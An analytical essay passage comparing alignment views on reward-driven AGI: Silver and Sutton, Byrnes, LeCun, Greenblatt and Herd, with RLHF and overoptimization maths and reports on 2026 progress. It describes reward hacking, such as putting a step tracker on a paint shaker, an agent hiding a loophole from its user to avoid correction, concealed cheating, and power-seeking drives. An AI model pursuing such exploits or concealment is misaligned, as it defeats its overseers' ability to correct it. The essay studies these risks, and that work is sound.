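The agent chooses actions to maximize r, while a slower process chooses the weights to maximize the user's satisfaction. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every thousand steps the user takes and 1 point for every hour of sleep. It starts nagging the user to go for walks at midnight, and the user complains. The slower process then lowers the weight on steps and raises the weight on sleep. The agent collects many measurements between complaints, so a little human feedback can direct a lot of learning.

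Silver and Sutton claim that letting human feedback change the reward has a safety benefit. If a company told an agent to maximize paperclips, signs of human concern could change the reward long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set each other goals and revise them when somebody games the system, but add that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also expect the slowness of real-world experiments to limit how fast such an AI could improve itself. But they concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

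### The snake pit

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton about where AI is going but strongly disagrees with their plan for controlling it. He first considers rewards based on measurements. An agent rewarded for steps recorded by a wearable tracker can take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results after five years can steal money to hire tutors, or bribe or threaten the examiner.

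User feedback looks like the remedy, since a user whose tracker is in a paint shaker will probably complain. Silver made this point on DeepMind's podcast, saying that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and stop making so many paperclips, though he also said "I don't want to claim that we have the answers".

Byrnes pictures the two-level scheme as a pair of big red buttons, marked "good" and "bad", connected to a small learning algorithm that sets the weights on perhaps 100 measurements, though he says he may have misread the sketch. He calls the space of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and objects that if every possible setting gives the agent dangerous aims, a clever method of choosing between them won't help.

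His examples don't fully support that claim. They show that a very capable agent could exploit each measurement, but not that every combination is dangerous at every level of ability. A tutor that can only choose the next Spanish exercise, for example, has no way to threaten an examiner. Silver and Sutton also propose a neural network, which can represent far more than weighted sums. A good reward function might be among those it can represent, but it is unclear whether users' complaints would lead to it.

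A capable agent that can foresee the user's complaint might have reason to prevent it. Suppose that the paint shaker earns 100 points a day, honest coaching earns 8, and the agent plans over 30 days. If the user finds out after two days and the new weights close the loophole, the agent collects 2 × 100 + 28 × 8 = 424 points. If it keeps the user from finding out, it collects 3,000.

Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that their scheme can also be seen as one where the user's feedback is the agent's whole objective and the measurements are only a means to it. The agent would then have no reason to protect the paint shaker for its own sake. But Byrnes replies that the agent could force people to give good feedback, which is the same problem as with his reward button.

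Silver and Sutton say that people can often correct a bad reward function by trial and error. This seems right for agents that can't anticipate the correction or do anything about it, which includes most existing agents. Their paper does not consider an agent that can do both.

One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve specification gaming in order to make models more capable, because a model that cheats on its training tasks doesn't acquire the skills those tasks are supposed to teach. Byrnes agreed in part. He expected AI companies to get rid of flagrant lying and cheating by ordinary debugging, because a system that can learn that right answers are good can learn in the same way that obvious lies are bad. But a reward that depends only on outward behaviour can't punish cheating that developers can't see, and may teach the agent to hide it.

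Byrnes also considers giving the agent only short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. Such an agent has little reason to plot against anyone, but it also can't carry out the long plans that make Silver and Sutton's agents attractive. Other researchers at DeepMind have studied a related method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which rewards each step for its immediate results and for whether an overseer approves of where it seems to be leading. They consider effective strategies that people don't understand dangerous, while Silver and Sutton see them as the main reason to build the agent. Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting to produce AGI, so he unhappily agrees with Silver and Sutton on this point.

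### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since started a company to pursue the idea. In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup* that Silver had left Google DeepMind to set up Ineffable Intelligence in London. Investors soon valued the company at $5.1 billion, although The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence* noted that it had no product, revenue or public roadmap. The UK government's Sovereign AI (2026) announced an investment in April, and Kahn (2026) reported in September that six cofounders had joined Silver.

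Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* explains why the venture capital firm Sequoia invested in the company. It describes a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." This goes further than the 2025 paper, which left room for language models inside the agent. An investor's announcement is not a technical specification, but if this one is accurate, a well-funded company is trying to build something close to the learner that Byrnes describes, which starts out knowing almost nothing and gets no habits from human text. That makes his forecast about what people will try to build look more plausible, although it is no evidence that they will succeed.

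Sutton presented the paper in a public talk, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), after winning the Turing Award. He is less worried than Silver. In another talk, quoted by Byrnes, he asked why people already feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet", and suggested that the fear may come from us rather than from the AIs. Byrnes replies that Sutton's own paper makes confident predictions about AIs that don't exist yet by reasoning about their algorithms. The same kind of reasoning can be applied to what those AIs will want.

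### LeCun's fixed drives

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He thinks this is possible because people have already learned how the world works, mostly by watching. He wants machines to learn the same way, and gives reward a much smaller role than Silver and Sutton do. In colloquium slides from the same year, LeCun (2022) compares learning to a cake. Learning to predict what comes next is the cake itself, and provides millions of bits of information per example. Reward is the cherry, because it provides only a few bits now and then.

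Reward still determines what LeCun's agent wants. He turns it upside down and calls it a cost, or "discomfort", which the agent tries to keep low. The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers write and training never changes. TC is the trainable critic. The intrinsic cost is itself a weighted sum of separate drives:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

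LeCun suggests drives to avoid damage, dangerous heat and low energy reserves, along with curiosity and a drive to stand up and walk. He also suggests social drives, which would make the agent enjoy human company and praise, and find human pain unpleasant.

The critic learns to see discomfort coming. A memory module stores each state along with its intrinsic cost. During training, the critic looks at a past state from time τ and tries to predict the intrinsic cost a little later, at time τ + δ. In the simplest case, training reduces the squared error:

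‖IC(s at τ + δ) − TC(s at τ)‖²

To act after careful thought, the agent estimates the current state of the world and proposes a sequence of actions. Its world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. The agent then works out how a small change to each action would affect the total cost, adjusts the sequence to lower it, and repeats this until the plan is good enough. It carries out the first action or first few actions, then starts again. It can also train a faster policy to copy the results, much as people stop having to think about a skill they have mastered.

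Unlike MuZero, LeCun's design can use the fixed intrinsic cost to score imagined states as well as real ones, which matters for safety. If the world model predicts that a plan will leave someone in pain, the drive against human pain counts against the plan immediately, even if the critic has never learned to penalize such plans. This makes goal misgeneralization of the kind seen in CoinRun less likely, at least for consequences that the world model can predict. For more distant consequences, the agent has to rely on the critic.

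LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost be immutable, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But a separate module, the configurator, sets the weights u₁ to uₖ to suit the current task. Suppose one plan drains the battery, for a cost of 2, and hurts nobody, while another saves the battery but causes someone pain, for a cost of 1. If the configurator weights pain five times as heavily as the battery, the agent compares 2 with 5 and chooses the first plan. If it weights them equally, the agent compares 2 with 1 and chooses the second. The configurator can therefore reduce the influence of a drive that nobody can rewrite, so the safety of the design depends partly on what controls the configurator.

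LeCun has increasingly answered worries like this with guardrails. In 2022, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* already listed violating "hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the things that would cause the agent discomfort. He has since argued for what he calls objective-driven AI, which can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within guardrails built into its architecture. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own proposal, which has submission to humans and empathy as guardrails, along with many simpler ones such as not running people over. He left Meta at the end of that year and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which builds world models.

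A guardrail that works as a strict constraint is stronger than a penalty. In the reward functions for self-driving cars that Knox and colleagues examined, enough reward from the rest of the trip would outweigh a crash, whereas a planner with a strict constraint rejects any plan predicted to break it, whatever the benefits. But somebody still has to define the violation. For running people over, that requires a reliable way to detect people and predict their movements, which is difficult but fairly well understood. "Empathy" and "submission" are as hard to define in a constraint as in a reward.

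### An attempt to build empathy

In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) first objects to the ordinary drives. An agent that dislikes having an empty battery, and suspects that people may not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Pain and curiosity cause similar problems. Removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because many useful goals also give an agent reasons to seek control. Treating the agent well wouldn't be enough either if it lacks the social instincts that lead most people to return kindness.

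The social drives are supposed to supply the missing part. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes tries to work out how someone might build them. In his version, workers watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether people nearby are happy, whether someone is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers combine the scores, counting pain as negative, and train a neural network to predict the total for any frame. They then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost module.

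Byrnes then imagines the robot strapping people to beds and giving them endless heroin, until they are so delirious that they thank it for keeping the drip running. The network might well give this scene the highest scores for company, happiness and praise, and detect no pain. Byrnes argues that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect the robot not to do this. He doesn't say that it necessarily would, since people also avoid heroin even though their brains would find it rewarding.

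The design could go wrong in two places. The network has to score scenes unlike any that the workers labelled, and the critic has to judge plans unlike any that the agent has tried. The agent's search makes errors in both matter more, because it looks for whatever scores best, which favours options that have been scored too highly by mistake. Byrnes gives the example of a robot that enjoys films of happy people and finds a flaw in its own reward function while editing one, when it discovers that a strange visual texture makes the film even more enjoyable.

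LeCun's planning method could make this worse. Researchers who want to fool an image classifier calculate how each pixel affects its output, then change the pixels in the most effective direction. LeCun's agent similarly calculates how its actions affect the output of its own cost function, then adjusts them to lower that output. The agent is somewhat more constrained because it can only choose actions and can't set pixels directly, but the robot with the film-editing software can get around this by using the software to change pixels.

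One could fairly answer that LeCun wrote a vision paper, in which every component is only a sketch. Byrnes anticipates this answer, writing that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species, nobody would accept "there are details to work out" as an answer to whether it would care about people. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he calls LeCun's proposal and Silver and Sutton's "fundamentally doomed", but gives them credit for having proposals at all. His reply shows that LeCun's plan is missing its most important part. It is weaker as a prediction of what LeCun would build, because Byrnes had to invent the labelled video himself.

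### A classifier with a leash

Byrnes's labelled video is a crude version of the reward model in RLHF, which has worked well for chatbots. Barnett similarly proposes using a language model's own judgements. A commenter on Byrnes's talk observed that AI companies already write out principles in English and have one language model judge another by them. This counts against the claim that reward functions can't be written in natural language. Byrnes replies to such proposals that putting a learning algorithm inside the reward function changes the form of specification gaming but doesn't get rid of it.

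RLHF copes with flaws in its reward model partly by limiting how far training can go. If π is the model being trained, π₀ is the model it started as, and r is the reward model's score for an answer, the objective is to maximize:

J(π) = average r − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) over the answers y that the new model gives, and it is zero if the probabilities have not changed. β (beta) sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

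The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the objective is J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Training therefore multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and the probability of an answer the original model would never give stays at zero.

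Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the original model's answers exploit a loophole that earns a reward of 10, and the rest earn 1. With β = 5, the loophole answers have a weight of 0.001 × e² ≈ 0.0074 and the ordinary answers have a weight of 0.999 × e^0.2 ≈ 1.22, so about 0.6 per cent of the new model's answers exploit the loophole. With β = 1, the weights are 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22.0 and 0.999 × e ≈ 2.7, and the share rises to about 89 per cent. The reward model has the same flaw in both cases, but with β = 5 it hardly matters, because people rarely write such answers and the penalty keeps the new model close to what people write.

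### How far developers can push a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimizing harder against a learned reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in their place. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

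They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. When they simply sampled many answers and kept the one that the small reward model liked best, the gain in true score followed a curve of this form:

gain = d (a − b d)

For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d. Larger reward models did better, but their curves also peaked. The KL penalty kept the model from moving as far, much as stopping training early would, but it didn't improve the true score at any given distance.

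Silver and Sutton hope that feedback can repair a reward as the agent learns. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this idea with language models and simulated human preferences. In each round, the reward model was retrained on fresh judgements of the latest language model's answers, and the language model was then trained again. Over-optimization tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models got closer to the true preferences, as Silver and Sutton would predict. But the gains also shrank, and the results depended a good deal on which model each round started from. Restarting from the original model each time was safe but limited how much the model could improve. With other starting points, the model often failed to recover from over-optimization in the early rounds. An agent that learns continuously throughout its life could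 return to its original model only if its designers were willing to discard what it had learned.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines a language model researcher who isn't worried about over-optimization, because an over-optimized chatbot just prints "bean bean bean", which is useless but harmless. Byrnes answers that this happens because the chatbot's abilities came from pretraining, and too much reinforcement learning damages them. In an agent that gets its abilities from reinforcement learning, more training would make it better at pursuing whatever the flawed reward favours. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Wolf and colleagues tested such an agent.

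### Whether a self-taught agent can learn gently

Byrnes's main objection to a trained classifier is that a brain-like AGI would have to optimize against it harder than RLHF does. He argues that mild optimization prevents RLHF from making a language model worse, but a brain-like AGI limited to mild optimization would never get any better, because it has to build all its behaviour from reward.

We can check this with the formula for the best model. Suppose a task has 100 steps with ten options at each step, and only one sequence succeeds honestly. An untrained agent that acts at random finds that sequence with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Success earns a reward of 10 and failure earns 1. For the trained agent to succeed about half the time, exp(9/β) must be about 10¹⁰⁰, so β can be no more than about 0.04. If the task also has a single loophole that earns 11 and is as hard to find as the honest solution,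 the trained agent at this setting chooses the loophole about 130 billion times as often as the honest solution.

Suppose instead that the agent is a pretrained language model that already succeeds honestly once in 100 attempts and uses the loophole once in a million. To succeed about half the time, it needs a β of only about 2, and it will then use the loophole about once for every 6,000 honest successes. The classifier has the same flaw, but this second agent is much safer because it started with human habits and didn't have to move far from them.

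This supports Byrnes, but only for an agent whose leash is tied to its untrained self. Developers could instead train the agent in stages, first letting it learn general skills at full strength from curiosity and simulated tasks, then tying the leash to the resulting agent and using the classifier gently. But a gentle second stage preserves whatever the first stage produced. In a language model, that is mostly ordinary human behaviour, but nobody knows what it would be in a self-taught agent.

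Continual learning adds a further difficulty. If developers reset the starting point to the newly trained agent after each round, the effects of the rounds compound. Five rounds at β = 5 with the same reward model give the same result as one round at β = 1, so the loophole from the earlier example rises from 0.1 per cent to 89 per cent. If developers never reset the starting point, the agent can't get far beyond what it could do at the start.

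Designers may be able to restrain what an agent wants without restraining what it knows. An actor-critic agent with a world model stores these in different places, so designers could in principle stop updating the critic while the world model went on learning. Byrnes calls this "under-sculpting" in *Reward Function Design*. An agent that stops adjusting its desires early will not fit the reward function closely enough to exploit its errors. He thinks this could help with specification gaming, although switching off the critic's learning after a set time would be too crude. The agent's desires would also depend on what happened to it before the cut-off, and it would have to extend them to ideas it first had later.

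LeCun's agent is better suited to this than one that learns everything from reward, because it gets most of its knowledge by predicting what it sees, so a gentle setting during training would impair its learning less. But it would still search for the lowest-cost plan every time it acted, and a penalty on training would not limit that search.

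## The view that language models will carry their advantages forward

Unlike an agent that teaches itself from reward, a pretrained language model starts out with ordinary human habits. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep the language model even when they add planning, memory and more reinforcement learning. If they do, the break with today's AI that Byrnes expects may never happen, and AGI may keep some of the good sense of today's chatbots.

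### Language models inside the next design

Byrnes expects the break to be sudden. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he treats the human cortex as proof that a far more powerful learning algorithm exists, one that nobody has found yet. He guesses that once the algorithm does anything impressive, turning it into superintelligence will take at most 30 more person-years of work, and that something like one gaming graphics card could train it to human level. *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make such jumps.

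Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed in his 2025 comments on the two essays. He thinks developers can move gradually between a language model and something like MuZero. If MuZero-like designs come back, he expects them to use language models as a component. He also points out that benchmark scores showed no large jump when the field moved from game-playing agents to language models.

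Greenblatt accepts that two designs on a smooth path can still differ a lot in how safe they are. But he expects much of the safety work to transfer, including RLHF, interpretability (methods for working out what a network is computing) and control (measures that stop an AI from doing damage even if its goals are harmful). RLHF looks the least likely to transfer, since it makes small adjustments to a model that already behaves much like a person. Control should transfer better because it doesn't rely on assumptions about the AI's goals, although it gets harder as the AI gets smarter.

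Byrnes replied that imitation would only get in the way of a brain-like learner. When Alice hears Bob say something strange, she may ask him what he means. If a module in her brain made her repeat Bob's words in the same situation, she would learn less. Being able to predict what Bob would say does help Alice, but Byrnes counts that as a different ability. Greenblatt answered that the label doesn't matter. Language models trained on random code from the internet get better at many other kinds of tasks, and people learn from one another too. If a new design can make any use of human data, he expects its abilities to rise more gradually through the human range.

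They also drew different lessons from Go. Byrnes compared today's language models to older Go programs, which played decently until DeepMind's AlphaGo overtook them with a new approach. Greenblatt replied that, if this comparison holds, language models will first automate a large part of human work, and overtaking them will then take a year or two and vast computing power, far more than a small team in a basement would have.

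AlphaGo's history partly supports each side. AlphaGo learned to imitate strong human players before it improved by playing against itself, which is the kind of mixture Greenblatt expects. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and beat it. Imitation was a useful stage that DeepMind could later drop, though in Go the rules always determine who has won.

Not everyone will start from a language model either, as the plans for Silver's company show. Byrnes adds that commercial failure wouldn't stop such work, since DeepMind built MuZero even though there was little money in it.

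### Practice on weaker versions

Greenblatt also argues that, on his gradual path, people would have a worse version of the new kind of AGI before they had a full one, and researchers could try out their safety methods on it. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, hopes that brain-like systems will "learn badly before they learn well", and that watching a machine improve itself will make people take the danger seriously.

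Byrnes doubts the weak versions will be much use. Researchers have worked on brain-like algorithms for decades, and the results are still toy models. He expects them to stay toys as long as language models can do the same things better and more cheaply. By the time that changes, he thinks they will be close to superintelligence. He also expects researchers to have made them run efficiently on ordinary chips by then, so no long engineering phase will slow things down.

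This part of the disagreement depends on the estimate of 30 person-years, which Byrnes presents as a guess. If it is too low by a factor of a thousand, there will be plenty of intermediate systems to study. But even then, studying them would not show how an agent behaves once it can hide its aims, because weaker versions can't do that.

Another commenter suggested that well-behaved language models could do the safety research on the new agents. Byrnes answered that very capable humans are already available for this work and haven't solved the problem. He expects language models to help about as much as earlier research tools such as search engines did. That estimate already looks too low for programming. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

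### Adding what language models lack

Herd spent more than 20 years in a laboratory that built computer models of the brain, and he expects AGI to resemble the brain only loosely. He puts the chance at 50 to 90 per cent that the first AI capable of taking over the world will be a language model with human-like faculties added to it. In *Real AGI* he lists these as reasoning, reflection on one's own thinking, autonomy, and learning from experience. He then matches four kinds of human learning with counterparts in a language model:

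- Working memory corresponds to the context window, which is the text that a model can take into account at once.
- General knowledge and habits correspond to changes in the model's weights as it gains experience.
- Memory for particular events corresponds to a searchable store of text.
- Learning from reward, which in people involves dopamine and a powerful critic, corresponds to reinforcement learning that continues after deployment.

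When he wrote this in 2024, Herd thought that language model agents had "one and a fraction" of the four. He expected the rest to be fairly easy to add, compared with inventing language models. A commenter objected that the connections between the parts would also have to be learned, and that this would be the bottleneck. Herd had worked on two projects that joined models of different mental faculties, and he agreed that joining them had been a nightmare. He thinks a language model makes the job easier because it is flexible enough to operate the other parts. He has since admitted that he was largely wrong in 2023 about how soon memory and planning software would turn language models into useful agents.

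Most of the memory developers have added so far is outside the model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes agents that split off a subtask, finish it, and replace all the intermediate steps with a short summary, which cuts the text they need in active use to a tenth. The model's weights don't change. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes going further and training a model to write notes that improve its later work. The training would test the notes on similar and dissimilar tasks, so that the model learns when to use them, and would penalize long notes. No experiment supported the proposal.

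Notes help with safety because people can read them and delete the bad ones. But Herd warns that training might make the notes so dense that they are hard to follow. He also wants a separate copy of the model to review each plan before the agent carries it out, which would catch some bad plans if the reviewer is trustworthy.

But Herd doesn't expect the values of today's chatbots to carry over automatically. He thinks memory and self-direction will change what the whole system pursues. In a 2025 reply to Byrnes, he wrote that the only real advantage such agents seem to have over model-based reinforcement learners is that they currently do most of their thinking in readable text that largely reflects their actual reasoning. Developers could easily give that up to save money. So although Herd disagrees with Byrnes about what people will build first, he accepts much of what Byrnes says about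 the danger.

### Byrnes's dilemma

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that language models can't keep both their good behaviour and their lead over other kinds of AI. If they continue to get their abilities mainly by imitating people, he thinks they will never get far beyond what people already know, and a different design will overtake them. If somebody does find a way to take them far beyond human knowledge, he thinks it could only be through consequentialism, which would make them ruthless too. He expects them to be overtaken, but considers both outcomes dangerous.

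He illustrates this with a thought experiment. Millions of language models go into a sealed box that contains a virtual world, and nobody opens it for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity has been through something similar. People in 30,000 BC had the same kind of brain as people today, and their descendants invented writing, mathematics and industry without any outside teacher. Byrnes thinks language models as we know them could not make comparable progress in the box.

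He divides such progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. Language models can generate ideas, but selection is harder, because a model that filters ideas only by its own evaluations will also keep its mistakes and build on them.

An invented example shows how quickly mistakes can accumulate. Suppose that each new idea has a 95 per cent chance of being right and depends on the idea before it. The chance that a chain of 50 ideas contains no mistake is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If a test passes every correct idea and catches nine mistakes out of ten, only about 0.5 per cent of the ideas that pass are wrong, and the chance that a chain of 50 contains no mistake rises to about 77 per cent.

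Byrnes says that any test good enough to keep the box going for centuries has to depend on whether ideas, plans and strategies work. Such a test acts as an objective that the models will learn to pursue. To accumulate what they have learned, the models will also have to update their weights repeatedly, so human text will make up a shrinking share of what has shaped them, until its influence fades away.

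The test may not reward ruthlessness in every field. A program that checks mathematical proofs rewards valid proofs, and a model can't get a false theorem past it by charming or threatening anyone. But deceiving people can make a strategy for running a company work better. So how far Byrnes's conclusion holds depends on what the models are learning and how the test measures success.

A commenter on the same essay suggested permanently reserving a share of the updates for character training, which teaches a model to behave like a decent, conscientious person. The commenter thought this was more than 50 per cent likely to keep such AIs nice, but was less sure about superintelligence. People also interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often strengthens those values. An AI might do the same by checking each update against its existing character.

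Regular character training limits how far a model's own lessons can dilute its earlier training. If a model starts with 10 units of human text and adds 10 units of its own lessons every year, human text makes up 10 per cent of the total after nine years and keeps shrinking. If developers instead reserve a fifth of each update for character training, human text and character training together make up 28 per cent after nine years, and their combined share never falls below 20 per cent.

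Keeping character training at a fixed share of the training data doesn't guarantee that its influence on the model stays the same, though. The model might learn to be kind in the situations that character training covers and ruthless everywhere else. In a field that only the AIs understand, the AIs would have to write the character training examples themselves, and a model whose values had already drifted would be a poor judge of whether its next update was safe.

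Real companies also don't seal the box. Another commenter observed that a series of models can learn even if no single model does. Users complain about one version, its developers change the training, and the next version behaves better. People still do some of the selecting, so the models don't need a ruthless objective of their own. Byrnes would answer that the market for AIs that don't need people is enormous, so somebody will try to build them. That is a good reason to expect someone to try, but companies could still make a lot of progress with people involved.

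### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

One objection to Byrnes's box is that people invented writing, so a perfect imitator of people would invent it too. If language models can't, they must be imperfect imitators, and better training might fix that. They might pick up people's social instincts as well.

Byrnes answered in March 2026 with an argument about continual learning, by which he means the kind of lasting change that turns a 15-year-old into an expert 20 years later. He distinguishes this from keeping track of new information, as when a model looks up a user's favourite colour in a database. Someone from 30,000 BC with a thousand modern textbooks couldn't start designing a laser scanner, because every sentence would depend on concepts they lacked. They would first need years of study, which would change them.

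His main example uses the deep Q-network, an early DeepMind agent that learned to play Atari games from reward:

1. The agent starts out knowing nothing and learns the game Breakout over a million training steps, updating its weights as it goes.
2. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, watches and learns to predict the agent's moves.
3. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by choosing the moves it predicts.

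The transformer may well play as skilfully as the agent did by the end. But if the agent carried on, it would keep finding new and better strategies. Byrnes says the transformer wouldn't, because its fixed weights would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the agent's weights. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this by finding the agent's learning algorithm and running it. A real transformer is limited to the closest approximation it can compute. By the same reasoning, a language model can imitate Joe before and after a month of studying mathematics, but it can't imitate his learning process well enough to develop a new field over several years.

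Some commenters thought Byrnes was blaming imitation for a limit of the transformer. A transformer passes information up through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, so it can carry out only about that many sequential steps before it outputs a token. Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate a small number of weight updates in this way, but not a million.

A language model can get around the limit by thinking in text, since each token it writes becomes input for the next. Ten thousand tokens and a hundred layers allow a million successive steps. One commenter argued that a model could write a clear explanation of a new concept, read it back, and use it to reach the next concept, much as a person uses notes. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that suit the way it reads.

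A language model's top layers can pass what they have worked out back to the bottom layers only through the token the model writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, whereas updating the weights can change billions of numbers. Byrnes adds that the model has to make sense of its own notes afresh each time it produces a token. He confidently predicts that a model trained on text with all trace of linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) removed could not extend the subject, even with the best textbooks and unlimited scratch paper.

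The same commenter replied that linear algebra consists mostly of a handful of important contributions, and that people reached it by a long and inefficient route, as a model might. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require inventing anything as deep, given how many useful improvements could come from existing ideas.

Readers also pointed to experiments in which transformers seem to learn how to learn by watching other agents improve. Byrnes proposed testing this by stopping the recordings before the teacher has finished improving, then checking whether the student goes on to discover better strategies than any it saw. He found no such result in the papers he had read, and one reader who had offered a graph as an example agreed that they had misread it. Another reader reported training a small non-transformer network on 50-step runs of a standard algorithm for choosing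 between slot machines, and said that it kept learning up to the hundredth step. This hints that imitation can teach a simple learning rule, but choosing between slot machines requires no new concepts.

Byrnes's argument is fairly convincing about models with frozen weights, at least for learning that builds up over years. It applies much less to the systems that Greenblatt and Herd expect, because these could update their weights. Byrnes agrees that a language model that trained on its own discoveries would count as a continual learner. He doesn't think such a set-up would get far, but he declined to argue the point and said we would find out in time.

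### The record up to October 2026

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes wrote that language models would never scale to superintelligence, whatever developers added to them, and that we would probably find out "quite soon". Over the next 16 months, the models improved greatly at mathematics. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

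These problems had known answers, but language models have also begun to do research. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors.

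Earlier in the year, Byrnes noted that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. We can't judge from the number of manuscripts whether that has changed, since a mathematician can prove an important theorem with existing concepts. He also pointed out that people did mathematics for centuries without a proof checker. But if models make discoveries by training against a checker, they have gone beyond human data in at least one field, and the first half of his dilemma looks weaker there. Their progress would then depend on a reward, as he predicts in the second half.

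ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of learning on the job. It puts a model into small game-like worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test launched in March 2026, the best score among the leading models was about 0.5 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

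The gap between Astra's two scores shows how much a model can gain by using its context better, without any change to its weights. That counts against anyone who expected frozen models to fail in unfamiliar settings. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and learning a short game is far easier than developing a new science. In an earlier exchange about programming tasks that take people eight hours, Byrnes said that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do them by recombining what they already knew. He could say the same of the games, but then almost any success would fit his theory. His proposed experiment, which removes linear algebra from the training text, would be a fairer test. When he proposed it, he said that nobody had tried it.

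AI companies also report that language models are doing more of the companies' research. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) noted that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

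An outside test had less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they fit Byrnes's view that selecting good ideas is harder for language models than producing them.

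If these trends continue, language models might find the next design themselves. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely, but says in *Foom & Doom 1* that he isn't sure he would care, because the new design would be just as dangerous whoever invented it. So evidence that language models are good at AI research weakens his forecast that they will stall, but it doesn't show that developers will keep using them.

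Progress on continual learning itself is harder to judge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in early 2026, explains that the problem is difficult because a model trained on something new tends to lose what it knew before. The usual remedies are to mix old material with the new, or to leave the main weights alone and add a small set of trainable ones. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory network that updates its weights when the input is surprising. Google's Nested Learning method combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. In February 2026, Sakana AI presented a network that reads a document and directly produces a small weight update for a language model.

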